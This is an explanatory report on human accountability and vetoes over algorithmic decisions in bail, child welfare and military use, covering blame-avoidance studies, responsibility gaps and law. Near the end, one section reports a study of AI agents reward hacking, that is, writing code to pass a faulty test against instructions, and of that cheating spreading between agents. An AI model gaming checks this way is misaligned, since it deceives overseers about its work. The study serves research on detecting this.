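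The difference-in-discontinuities design compares defendants just below and just above the line between 13 and 14 points, who are much alike except that only those below it received the recommendation. After the law, lenient bail was 12.7 percentage points more common just below the line than just above it. The gap was already 6.5 points before the law, because judges treated the labels "moderate" and "high" differently and because more of the defendants just above the line had a previous felony conviction. The gap therefore grew by about 6.2 points, an increase of roughly 40% over the 16% rate of lenient bail among defendants with 14 points.

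The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so some of the change could have come from judges using it for the first time. To estimate how often judges had already used it, Albright looked at the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. Crossing that line changed the rate of lenient bail by 7.9 percentage points before the law and 9.9 after it. The ratio suggests that judges had already used the risk level in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the other 20%, the recommendation itself raised the rate of lenient bail near the threshold by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points, or 30 to 40%.

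Albright also examined defendants who faced only misdemeanour charges and had no risk factors. Any judge could see that these people were low risk, so the label gave judges almost no new information. The rate of lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

Most of the judges already had the information behind the recommendations, so these results are hard to explain by information alone. They fit the idea that a recommendation from the legislature protected judges from blame. Albright also offers supporting anecdotes. During bail reform in New York City, judges reportedly said in court that they were releasing people only "because the law forced them to". In Milwaukee, a defendant given low bail went on to commit a lethal crime, and the district attorney faced calls for removal, partly because the bail decision did not match the risk assessment.

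But Albright had no measure of what Kentucky's judges feared, and the figures allow other explanations. Some judges may have believed that elected legislators were entitled to set bail policy. Others may have followed the recommendation to avoid having to give a reason for rejecting it. The model doesn't settle the question either, because the threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. It moves to 33% whether the cost of a wrong release halves from 4 to 2 or the cost of a wrong detention doubles from 1 to 2. Judges may therefore have felt safer releasing people, or less comfortable jailing them against the state's advice.

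If lenient bail rose from 31% to about 46% in cases where the law recommended it, judges still overrode the recommendation in more than half of those cases. Albright measured bail decisions but not later offences or missed hearings, so the study does not show whether the extra releases were good decisions.

### Whether the public blames officials as they expect

Legal scholars have made a prediction much like the model's. Harry Surden, for instance, argued that judges who follow a risk score can point to it afterwards, but may face a backlash if they release someone despite a high score. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024) tested this on the American public in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*.

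More than 2,700 people read about a judge who gave probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then drove drunk again and killed a pedestrian. In one version, the judge decided alone. In others, an algorithm had recommended either probation or prison, so the judge had either followed or rejected its advice. In still others, the advice came from an experienced probation officer, or from both the officer and the algorithm. Participants rated how much they blamed the judge.

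Compared with deciding alone, following the algorithm increased blame for the judge by 9% of the scale, and rejecting it increased blame by 6%. The difference between these two figures could have been due to chance, and advice from the probation officer had much the same effect as advice from the algorithm. Respondents blamed the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but they did not blame the judge any less for that. None of this affected whether they would vote for the judge. In a follow-up with 1,423 people, the differences were smaller and not statistically significant.

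The follow-up suggests why following the algorithm did not protect the judge from blame. Many respondents thought that a judge who did so should have relied more on personal judgement, and those who thought so blamed the judge more. When the judge had rejected the algorithm, the respondents who trusted experts most assigned about 33% more blame than those who trusted them least. The public may therefore disagree about whether a judge who overrides a tool is being reckless or conscientious.

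This is weaker evidence against the blame account than it may seem. Officials act on the blame they expect, and they may expect it from prosecutors, newspapers and election opponents, who have more reason than survey respondents to search a case file. Kentucky's recommendation also came from a state law, whereas the algorithm in the survey was backed only by its designers' expertise. Every version of the survey's story ended in a wrongful release. Ozer and colleagues could not test blame for jailing someone needlessly, because no story could establish what that person would have done if released. Their results do undermine the claim that voters will forgive an official for following a machine, so judges who believe it are probably mistaken.

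### Experiments on passing responsibility to a machine

*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) reports a laboratory experiment in which 149 people in Germany solved logic puzzles, then chose whether their own answers or an agent's would determine a payment to someone else. For about half, the agent was another participant. For the rest, it was an algorithm that performed exactly as well as the participants. The people who stood to receive the payments could reward or punish the decision-maker by adding up to €4 to their earnings or taking up to €4 away, depending on the choice and its outcome.

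After a failure, people who had relied on their own answers received an average bonus of about €0.85, while those who had delegated to the algorithm received €1.30. Delegating to another person made little difference, with averages of €0.73 and €0.83. So people did seem to receive less blame when they had delegated to a machine. The evidence is modest because the effect for the algorithm was only just significant, and finding an effect in one group but not the other is weaker evidence than showing that the two groups differ. An earlier experiment by Gogoll and Uhl had found the opposite, with observers rewarding people less for delegating to a machine than to a person.

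The decision-makers did not take much advantage of this leniency. About 56% delegated to the algorithm and 46% to the other person, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The people who delegated were mainly those who thought they had done badly on the puzzles.

Managers seem to find a human scapegoat more useful than an AI one. In *Managerial advice-taking*, Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch (2023) asked 143 managers from German-speaking countries to forecast a company's sales of walking aids. Each manager was given a forecast from either a human marketing expert or an AI system, which the researchers had deliberately made poor. The managers could correct it, and they earned more if the final figure was accurate. If it was wrong by more than 10%, they would have to justify themselves in writing to a board that would question their competence. Some managers could avoid this by leaving the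 adviser's forecast unchanged.

When the adviser was human, this way out reduced managers' average correction from 5.1% to 2.8%. The average error of their final forecasts rose from 17.0% to 18.4%, though this rise could have been due to chance. When the adviser was an AI system, the average correction was 5.2% without the way out and 6.0% with it, even though the rules gave managers the same protection. Aschauer and colleagues suggest that managers doubt whether their superiors would accept an AI system's error as an excuse. Managers who felt at ease with the AI system left more of its forecast uncorrected. The groups were small, with only 23 managers in one of them, and the difference between human and AI advisers fell just short of statistical significance.

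People may also want to avoid feeling responsible. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, gave 5,639 participants in two studies a choice between two donations, one paying for a mosquito net for one child and the other for vitamin A for seven children. Participants could decide themselves or delegate the choice, and those who delegated would never learn the result. In the first study, 17% delegated when the delegate was an AI system and 7% when it was another person. In the second, with representative US and German samples, the figures were 28% and 18%.

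The second study also varied whether the choice was real. When actual donations depended on it, participants were more willing to delegate to AI (30%, against 26% when the choice was hypothetical) and less willing to delegate to a person (16% against 21%). They also rated AI's ability to make such choices slightly higher when the donation was real and an AI delegate was available. Hüholt and Szech interpret this as self-serving belief, in which people who wanted to avoid the decision persuaded themselves that the AI was good at it. If they are right, the wish to avoid responsibility can produce wrong beliefs about a machine, so the two are not always separate motives.

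It is plausible but not certain that officials withhold decisions from AI to protect themselves from blame. In the first study, 44% of those who delegated to AI said it would decide better, and only 19% said they wanted to hand over responsibility. Among those who delegated to another person, 4% said that person would decide better and 44% said they wanted to hand over responsibility. Participants may have given these reasons sincerely or to justify themselves. More than two-thirds of participants kept the decision even when they could delegate it to AI.

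### What pushes officials towards a machine or away from it

Fear of blame can thus lead an official to follow a machine or to reject it, depending largely on which option the machine recommends. An official who follows a cautious recommendation avoids both the kind of error that makes news and having to explain why a warning was ignored. If the machine recommends the option whose failures make news, these two concerns conflict, and the official will follow the recommendation only if it offers enough protection from blame. A judge who cared only about blame should therefore reject advice to release a defendant much more readily than advice to detain one.

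In 162 of the 232 overrides, the Dane County judge granted a signature bond when the recommendation was cash bail. This kind of override carries the most personal risk for the judge. These counts do not show what share of each kind of recommendation the judge rejected, but a judge thinking mainly of blame would have been reluctant to override so many recommendations of cash bail.

Who endorses the tool may also matter. Aschauer and colleagues argue that managers will use advisers to protect themselves from blame only if their superiors respect those advisers. By that reasoning, a recommendation in state law protects a judge better than one from an unknown company, even if the two formulas are equally accurate. None of these studies varied the endorsement alone, so its effect remains a guess.

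The evidence is better on making people explain their overrides. Aschauer and colleagues cite research by Fildes and Goodwin (2007), who found that forecasters made fewer and smaller adjustments to a statistical forecast when they had to justify the changes in writing. If an agency demands reasons only for overrides, following the machine is safer for officials, even when they suspect it is wrong. The result looks like automation bias, although the officials may not trust the machine at all. If the agency also asked for reasons for a sample of accepted recommendations, following the machine would no longer be a sure way to avoid scrutiny.

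Scrutiny can also change from week to week. Albright cites a finding by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) that judges become harsher after an unrelated local defendant is arrested for a violent crime. A judge learns nothing about the person now in court from that arrest, but it may remind the judge of the possible consequences of a wrong release.

To test whether fear of blame is behind its overrides, an agency could promise a random group of officials that nobody will hold a reasonable decision against them, whichever way they decide. If they override less than officials who have the same information but no such promise, blame is probably part of the reason. The agency could also make needless jailing easier to see. If 90 out of 100 released defendants with a certain score stayed out of trouble, a judge who jails nearly everyone with that score is probably jailing many people needlessly.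 The estimate would be rough, because judges may have released the people who seemed safest. Removing blame altogether would be a poor remedy, though, because blame, as Hood argues, can help to establish who is responsible for what.

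## The case that a person must answer for the decision

Supporters of responsibility retention hold that when the state jails or kills someone, a particular person must be open to blame for it, even if a machine would have made fewer mistakes. This differs from fear of blame, which gives officials a reason to avoid responsibility.

### What accuracy does not supply

On this view, whoever decides must be answerable, which means they can give reasons for the decision, must respond when others question those reasons, and face a penalty if the reasons were bad. A defendant sent to jail can ask the judge why. A higher court can examine the judge's reasons and reverse the order, and in many US states voters can remove the judge. A formula can produce a score and list the factors behind it, but nobody can penalise it for bad reasons.

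Suppose again that judges get 20% of bail decisions wrong and a tool gets 15% wrong. Supporters of this view can agree that the lower error rate matters, but it doesn't help the people whose cases the tool gets wrong. Someone jailed needlessly because of the tool's decision still wants to know why. The lower error rate is a reason for the state to use the tool, but it doesn't explain why this person should be in jail.

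People also defend answerability because of its effects. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe a worry among military ethicists that soldiers who can blame their technology will take less care to avoid mistakes. This argument would fail if a weapon made fewer mistakes than careful soldiers. Greater accuracy can't refute the claim that the state owes people an answerable decision-maker, because that claim doesn't depend on results.

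Keeping a human decision-maker does not guarantee that anyone will explain the decision, however. Kentucky's judges, for instance, decided bail by phone and needed only a word or two to justify an override. The argument for keeping a human is much stronger when the judge hears the defendant and explains the decision than when the judge does neither.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines which learn can leave nobody responsible for what they do. The argument has four steps:

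1. People are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can foresee and control it well enough.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody can. The maker answers for faults in the design, and the operator answers for misusing it.
3. A machine that learns changes its own rules as it takes in data, so neither the maker nor the operator can predict what it will do.
4. When such a machine causes harm, therefore, nobody meets the conditions for responsibility.

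Matthias called this a responsibility gap. In 2007 another philosopher, Robert Sparrow, applied the idea to weapons that choose their own targets. Sparrow started from the principle that a war can be fought justly only if someone is responsible for the deaths in it, then considered who that could be. The programmers could not foresee the weapon's choices and may have warned the army that some would be bad. The commander sent the weapon out but did not pick the target. The weapon can't suffer, so punishing it would be meaningless. Sparrow found no suitable candidate and concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

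Critics usually attack the first step of Sparrow's argument. The owner of an aggressive dog cannot foresee whom it will bite, but is still responsible for letting it loose. Similarly, a commander who knowingly sends out an unpredictable weapon has chosen to take a risk and can answer for that choice. Sparrow's point is still somewhat persuasive if the commander had good reason to think the weapon was safe.

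The argument also applies to fewer systems than its fame suggests. Anyone with the defendant's file could have recalculated the score from Kentucky's bail checklist, and most risk assessment tools are more like that checklist than like Matthias's learning machines. When people struggle to say who is responsible for such a tool's errors, it is usually because several people share the responsibility, as when legislators choose the cutoff, a company supplies the formula and a judge follows the result.

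Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, argue that an AI system cannot itself answer for a decision. Organisations hold people responsible through rewards and penalties, which work because people care about their freedom, status and limited time. Engineers can design an AI system to respond to incentives, but they can just as easily remove that response or delete the system's memory of a penalty. The philosophers Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders had proposed sanctions for misbehaving software, such as modifying or deleting it. Schmitz and Bryson reply that this no more holds software responsible than swatting a fly holds the fly responsible.

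### Rules for keeping responsibility with people

Schmitz and Bryson worry most about what they call ethics sinks, arrangements in which responsibility disappears because people wrongly treat a machine as the responsible party. An official who tells a rejected applicant that "the computer decided" has created one. Schmitz and Bryson attribute these sinks to the design of the software and the institution and propose three rules for avoiding them.

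- Every decision that involves AI must have a clear and fair line of human accountability.
- People must be able to check that the system works correctly in the setting where they use it.
- An agency should introduce AI only where this harms neither its faithful execution of the law nor its long-term stability.

Schmitz and Bryson base their model on the bureaucracy that the sociologist Max Weber described a century ago. A civil servant who follows the rules carries little personal blame, because responsibility passes up a chain of superiors to elected politicians. Officials have always justified decisions by pointing to procedures and precedents, and nobody blames the procedure itself. Schmitz and Bryson want AI to be treated the same way. They argue that an agency can delegate a good deal to software and remain answerable, as long as the chain of responsibility is intact.

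The requirement that people can check the system is harder to meet than they suggest. They accept that nobody fully understands how a large model works, but argue that officials can still judge it by its inputs and outputs. For example, if an AI system highlights the disputed points in two documents, a person can read both and see whether it found them. But a judge who is told that a defendant has a 15% risk of missing court can't check that figure by reading the file. The outcome won't prove it wrong either, since a defendant with a 15% risk may or may not miss court. Checking the scores requires following many defendants, and even then the selective labels problem limits what can be learned. So the judge who uses the tool can't answer for its accuracy, though the agency that runs it may be able to.

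Long-term stability is a reason to keep human officials that has little to do with any single decision. Schmitz and Bryson draw on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, who argued that public services benefit when officials have different moral outlooks. Such officials correct one another, and some will question or report a bad instruction. A government that replaced them with one AI system would lose that resistance, even if the system made fewer errors in ordinary years.

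### Whether citizens share this view

*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment on how people in the UK react when AI takes over government work. The researchers recorded their predictions and analysis plan before collecting data. Each of 1,198 participants read three short descriptions, one about taxes, one about welfare benefits and one about assessing risk for bail. Some descriptions had human officials doing the work, while others had AI doing it and explained the benefits. The rest also had AI doing the work and explained the benefits, but added a paragraph about one drawback: that the government would become dependent on the AI, that people could not fully contest its decisions, or that nobody could see how it reached them.

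| Description | Average sense of lost control (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| Human officials | 4.14 |
| AI, benefits only | about 4.5 |
| AI, benefits and dependence | 5.43 |
| AI, benefits and limited contestability | 5.36 |
| AI, benefits and opacity | 5.43 |

Hearing only about the benefits raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, but participants also felt they had less control. Adding any of the drawbacks reduced trust below its level for human officials, and about two-thirds of participants then wanted the state to use less AI. In a pre-test with 301 people, those who read about the limited ability to contest decisions were less likely to believe they could effectively challenge unfair treatment by the state.

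These results suggest that people care about being able to challenge a decision, which is part of answerability. They don't show that people insist on a human decision-maker, because Wuttke and colleagues did not test a version in which AI decided and a person heard appeals. The researchers also described human officials without a paragraph on their failings, so some of the effect may be a reaction to bad news of any kind. Limited contestability had nearly the same effect as the other two drawbacks.

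Personal experience of AI seems to change such opinions little. In an experiment on an online labour platform, researchers had either an algorithm or a human manager assign tasks to American workers, then surveyed about 1,500 of them several days later. Workers who got their tasks from the algorithm put in less effort, but they were as willing as the others to have algorithms make public decisions. Reading experts' comments about AI did change opinions, even among people who had started with the opposite view. But the comments had little effect on opinions about parole and other decisions about punishment, where support for algorithms was already lowest.

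That would be expected if people object to automated punishment for reasons other than accuracy, but also if they learned nothing about parole from general comments about AI. Even a large majority in favour of human judges would not prove that defendants are owed a human judge, though it would give governments a practical reason for caution, since courts depend on the public accepting their decisions.

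### What the law requires

Courts and legislators have mostly accepted that a person must remain responsible, but they have been vague about how much that person must do.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court reviewed the prison sentence of Eric Loomis, who had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The trial judge had mentioned his high scores on COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool whose maker kept the formula secret. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the accuracy of a secret formula and that he had a right to an individual sentence. The court upheld the sentence but ruled that judges may not use a score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, or treat it as the "determinative factor" in whether someone can safely remain in the community. Judges must also explain which other factors independently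 support the sentence. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

Requiring judges to give reasons that do not depend on the tool makes them answerable on paper. But a judge can nearly always find such reasons in a criminal record, so if the tool's score did change the sentence, the written reasons conceal its effect.

Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions include automated decisions authorised by a law that contains safeguards. A separate directive has a similar rule for police and criminal courts. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice narrowed a loophole that the word "solely" seems to leave for agencies that have someone sign each result. It ruled that a credit score can itself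 be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Whether the rule applies therefore depends on how much the person actually decides. The European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in November 2025.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act goes further by requiring that people can "effectively" oversee high-risk AI systems in use. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. This duty does not yet apply to courts and police. It was due to start in August 2026, but an amending law delayed it. That law came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for most stand-alone high-risk systems and cites late technical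 standards as one reason for the delay. The law firm DLA Piper confirms that this date covers law enforcement and the administration of justice. The Act does not cover military systems.

The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." People who authorise, direct or operate the weapons must do so "with appropriate care" and obey the law of war. The requirement for human judgment does not mean that a person must approve each attack. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for repeating wording that had been ambiguous since 2012, and Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, notes that "appropriate levels" was still not clearly defined.

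According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. That deadline passed in early September, and it is unclear whether a new text has replaced the 2023 one. Liang also reports that a Senate committee approved a draft defence bill in June that would require systems to let commanders and operators "exercise ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force.

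The main international text is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed. The declaration, which is not legally binding, calls for military AI to operate "within a responsible human chain of command and control."

### When the responsible person has no control

An official could satisfy all these rules by taking the blame for a system they cannot control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, after which much of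 the public criticism fell on the operators and pilots.

In a later case, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving and had cut the number of people in its test cars from two to one. Prosecutors charged the operator, who had been looking at a phone, but not Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The blame was not entirely misplaced, since the operator was at fault, but Uber's decisions had made safety depend heavily on one person's attention.

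The objection is serious because it relies on the same reasoning as the case for a human decision-maker. If a person must answer for a decision because people deserve a real explanation from someone who could have decided otherwise, an official without the time or information to disagree does not meet the requirement. Such nominal control may be worse than open automation, since the injured person believes that somebody responsible made the decision and stops looking for whoever did. Schmitz and Bryson accept this. In their framework, responsible people need both the freedom to decide and a reason to fear punishment, and a person in a moral crumple zone has reason to fear punishment but lacks the freedom to decide.

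### Whether some gaps are acceptable

In a 2022 article, the philosopher John Danaher questions whether every responsibility gap needs filling. He considers tragic choices, in which every option wrongs somebody, however good the reasoning behind it. A doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients faces such a choice. Whoever decides may suffer guilt and public anger for years despite having done nothing unreasonable. People already try to escape this burden by pretending that the choice was easy or by passing it to someone else. Danaher argues that handing some tragic choices to machines could reduce the burden, and that the resulting responsibility gap would sometimes be welcome. He does not claim that this holds for every hard decision.

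Danaher's argument for letting machines decide works best in emergencies, when someone has to choose quickly and has no good way to rank the options. It fits court decisions such as bail less well. Choosing a threshold for release is somewhat tragic, since every threshold wrongs somebody, but officials have time to debate it in advance and can change it later. If a legislature let a machine choose the threshold, it would spare itself some discomfort, but people in jail would lose the chance to contest a policy that somebody could have defended.

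### Moving responsibility to those who authorise the system

If the person at the end of the process has too little control, responsibility could rest with the people who approve the system, test it and set its limits. Santoro (2026), a professor of management, argues for this in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* He calls it an "oversight fallacy" to rely on someone who reviews a system's outputs after others have decided its aims and which data it uses. He wants governments to settle in advance what a system may optimise, when it must refer a case to a person and what should trigger a shutdown. Before winning a contract, suppliers would have to show that their product respects those limits.

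This reply answers much of Matthias's argument. Suppose an official approves a tool for 10,000 bail decisions a year, expecting 15% of them to be wrong. The official cannot foresee which 1,500 people will be affected, but can explain why 1,500 errors were acceptable, what the alternative was and how the agency would notice if the number rose to 2,500. If nobody tested the tool on local defendants, that failure can be traced to a specific person.

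A strike during the recent war in Iran shows why it matters who is held responsible. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that US forces mistakenly hit a girls' school that was labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. If that is what happened, the person who approved the strike may have had no way to see the mistake, while the people responsible for the data could have prevented it. A defence official told NOTUS that responsibility for the lawful use of AI lies with "the human operator and the chain of command". That wording could include those who authorised the system, but it also allows an inquiry to stop at the operator.

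For the reply to work, investigators must be able to trace an error back to a decision. Liang says the Senate committee's draft would help because it would require systems to keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target, and would set up a central store of reported failures and near misses. The authorisers must also be able to withdraw the system. An agency that has dismissed the staff who once did the work may be unable to withdraw it, and its director then has little more control than the operator. Finally, it must be possible to penalise people who may have changed jobs years before the harm came to light.

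Even with all this in place, a system that an agency has tested carefully may fail in a way nobody could have expected, and then nobody is to blame. The same is true when a careful judge releases a low-risk defendant who goes on to kill someone, so this gap in responsibility is not an objection to machines in particular.

The reply is weakest on what each defendant is owed. The legislators who approved a bail formula can defend its threshold, but they know nothing about the person it has just sent to jail, and they cannot consider an objection that applies only to that person. Someone with the power to change the result has to hear that objection. That person need not make every initial decision. A court could let the formula decide routine cases and give anyone it detains a hearing before a judge. The hearing would have to take place within hours, because a wrongly detained person stays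 in jail while waiting for it.

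## The case that a human veto is a safety margin, and when it only hides risk

A judge who reviews a formula's detention order gives the defendant someone accountable for it, and may also find that the formula was wrong. The safety-margin argument depends only on catching such errors. According to this argument, officials should keep a veto over a more accurate machine because they stop some of its worst errors, and the errors they add do less harm. Whether that is true in a particular office depends on what the reviewers know, which machine errors they catch and how many correct decisions they overturn.

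### What a reviewer can add

Reviewers are most useful when they have information the algorithm lacks. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial in a US county where teams of social workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. They investigate about 30%. For a random subset of the 4,681 cases, the teams could consult an algorithm that scored each child from 1 to 20 for the risk of entering foster care within two years. The algorithm used only past records, while the teams also had the new report, including what the caller had told the hotline.

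Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose teams could see the score. These teams investigated the highest-scoring children no more often than teams without the score, so the reduction did not come from following it. Their notes suggest that the score turned their attention to facts it left out, such as who had custody and what had recently changed at home. Nearly all the benefit came from complicated cases, such as those where the notes mentioned uncertainty. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a similar benefit in a trial with 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a risk score gave more services to the children at highest risk, and later reports of maltreatment fell.

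Both trials compared decisions made with and without a score, but measuring the safety margin requires comparing people who have the score with the score alone. Legal rules prevented Grimon and Mills from testing a group in which the score alone decided, so they estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated only the 30% of children with the highest scores. They favored the algorithm by assuming that skipping investigations workers had ordered would not have increased harm to any child. The teams with the score still did slightly better than this estimate, though the difference could have been due to chance.

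The workers' disagreements with the score also looked sound. Workers decided not to investigate the cases of some children with the top score of 20. These children later suffered harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above average if workers had not seen the score, but only 0.1 above average if they had.

A reviewer may also notice that a situation is unfamiliar. A machine trained on past cases can answer one unlike any of them without any sign that the answer is unreliable. Language models have a related weakness. *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, has 6,000 factual questions and penalises wrong guesses, so a model scores better by declining to answer than by guessing wrong. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at its highest effort setting, guessed on 51% of the questions it could not answer correctly,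 down from 92% for its predecessor. In November the firm put the newer GPT-6.2 Astra at 59%. Models differ widely, and the firm's October figure for Google's Gemini 4 Argon was 4%.

The test covers factual recall, which is a small part of most official decisions, but anyone who has to check a model's work benefits when it marks the questions it can't answer. An officer can then concentrate on those cases. If the model guesses instead, the officer has to find the errors among answers that all look equally confident.

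Reviewers who are less accurate than the machine can still help if they err in different cases and know when to trust their own judgment. Suppose a machine errs in 5% of two-option cases and a person in 20%, independently of each other. They will disagree in 23% of cases, with the person right in 4% and the machine right in 19%. A reviewer who overrode the machine at every disagreement would raise the error rate from 5% to 20%, so to help, the reviewer needs some way to tell which disagreements to act on.

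### The arithmetic of overrides

Suppose a machine errs in 50 of 1,000 cases. A reviewer catches 30 of these errors but also reverses 60 correct decisions. Total errors rise from 50 to 80, so on accuracy alone the agency should remove the reviewer. But if an uncaught machine error does 10 units of harm and a wrong reversal does 1, the reviewer reduces expected harm from 500 to 260. If the reviewer catches only 5 errors and still reverses 60 correct decisions, expected harm rises from 500 to 510.

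| | Machine alone | Reviewer catches 30 | Reviewer catches 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine errors that go through | 50 | 20 | 45 |
| Correct decisions reversed | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Total errors | 50 | 80 | 105 |
| Expected harm | 500 | 260 | 510 |

Let *k* be the number of times worse an uncaught machine error is than a wrong reversal. A veto reduces expected harm when

(machine errors caught) × *k* > (correct decisions reversed)

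For the veto to reduce harm, more than 1 / (1 + *k*) of overrides must be correct. When all errors are equally bad, *k* is 1 and more than half must be correct, as in the Dane County example. When *k* is 10, about 9% is enough. The reviewer who caught 30 errors was right in 33% of overrides, and the one who caught 5 was right in just under 8%. Any harm from delays caused by review also counts against the veto.

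The value of *k* depends on the job. It is high for an officer reviewing air strikes on buildings, because wrongly stopping a strike may only delay an attack, while wrongly allowing one may kill a family. A crew that wrongly stops its own battery from firing at an incoming missile may lose the people it was protecting, so *k* could be close to 1 or lower. An officer as skilled as the one reviewing air strikes could then do more harm than good.

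A veto can also become harmful when the machine improves. The reviewer who caught 30 errors was catching 60% of the machine's errors and reversing about 6% of its correct decisions. If an upgrade cuts the machine's errors to 5 per 1,000 and the reviewer's rates stay the same, they will catch 3 errors and reverse about 63 correct decisions. That prevents 30 units of harm and adds 63. With these figures, the veto does more harm than good once the machine errs in fewer than about 10 cases per 1,000. A reviewer who intervened less often after the upgrade could still help, but only if told how much the machine had improved.

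### Failures that many posts share

The arithmetic so far treats each case separately, but errors can also be correlated, meaning that many decisions fail together because they depend on the same system. Suppose 100 border posts all face a kind of drone that nobody has seen before. If each post relies on its own officer, each officer has an independent 20% chance of getting it wrong. If the posts all rely on one system, there is a 5% chance that all 100 get it wrong together.

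The officers fail at 20 of the 100 posts on average, and almost always at between 8 and 32. The chance that half or more of them fail is less than one in a billion. The shared system fails at 5 posts on average, because it has a 5% chance of failing at all 100 and otherwise works at all of them.

If each failed post does one unit of harm, the shared system is better, with an expected harm of 5 against 20. But if all 100 posts fail together, they may do extra harm *K*, because no working post is left to help the others. The shared system's expected harm is then 5 + 0.05*K*, which exceeds 20 when *K* is above 300. So the officers are the better choice only if all the posts failing together is more than four times as bad as 100 separate failures. That could be true of an air-defence network or a nuclear warning system. The case is weaker for bail decisions, where one wrong detention seldom makes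 another one worse.

The posts could also use the shared system and give each officer a veto. Suppose the officers are as good as the reviewer who caught 60% of errors. The average number of failed posts rises from 5 to 8, because the officers sometimes reverse correct decisions. But when the system fails, about 40 posts fail instead of 100.

Human vetoes provide a safety margin only if the officers judge independently. If they all see the same screen with the same data missing, most of them may accept the same error, and their vetoes will add mistakes in ordinary times without giving much protection in a crisis. Real officers also share training and orders, so their own mistakes would coincide to some extent.

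### How failures can spread between AI agents

AI agents may also fail together because they read each other's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. The agents solved programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed this test, or report the fault. A cheating agent broke the instructions by writing code designed to pass it.

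When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheater in each. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. An agency that tested such agents one at a time would badly underestimate the risk of a widespread failure.

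Rejecting bad work did not stop cheating from spreading either. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the shared record cheated too. A human veto could fail the same way if the official blocks a bad output but leaves it where other agents will read it. Warnings from honest agents worked better, holding cheating in the networks to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without them.

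These experiments used only programming tasks, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test every time it saw a cheat accepted. When the networks moved on to a second problem, no agent cheated. So the results show that failures can spread between agents, but not how often they would in a government office.

### Child welfare screeners and the wrong scores

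A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created a natural test of whether officials can spot bad advice. Call workers at the county's child welfare hotline decide which reports to investigate. From August 2016 they saw a risk score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child would enter foster care was 18 or higher, the software marked the case as a "mandatory screen-in", and workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. The county later discovered that the software had been miscalculating some of its inputs, often by recording a zero where a family had a history, so some of the scores workers had seen were wrong.

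De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores workers saw with the scores they should have seen. Workers investigated 66% of the cases marked as mandatory, but 57% of those the fault had marked by mistake. They were better at noticing when a score was too low than too high. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the others. When investigators visited families in this group, they opened a case for more than half of those with an understated score and for 15% of the rest.

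This is good evidence that people can correct a machine in real work, though it has limits. De-Arteaga and colleagues mostly judged errors against the corrected score, which is also only a prediction. Many of the wrong scores were only slightly wrong. Workers still investigated most of the cases that were marked as mandatory because of the fault, perhaps for good reasons or because refusing meant asking a supervisor.

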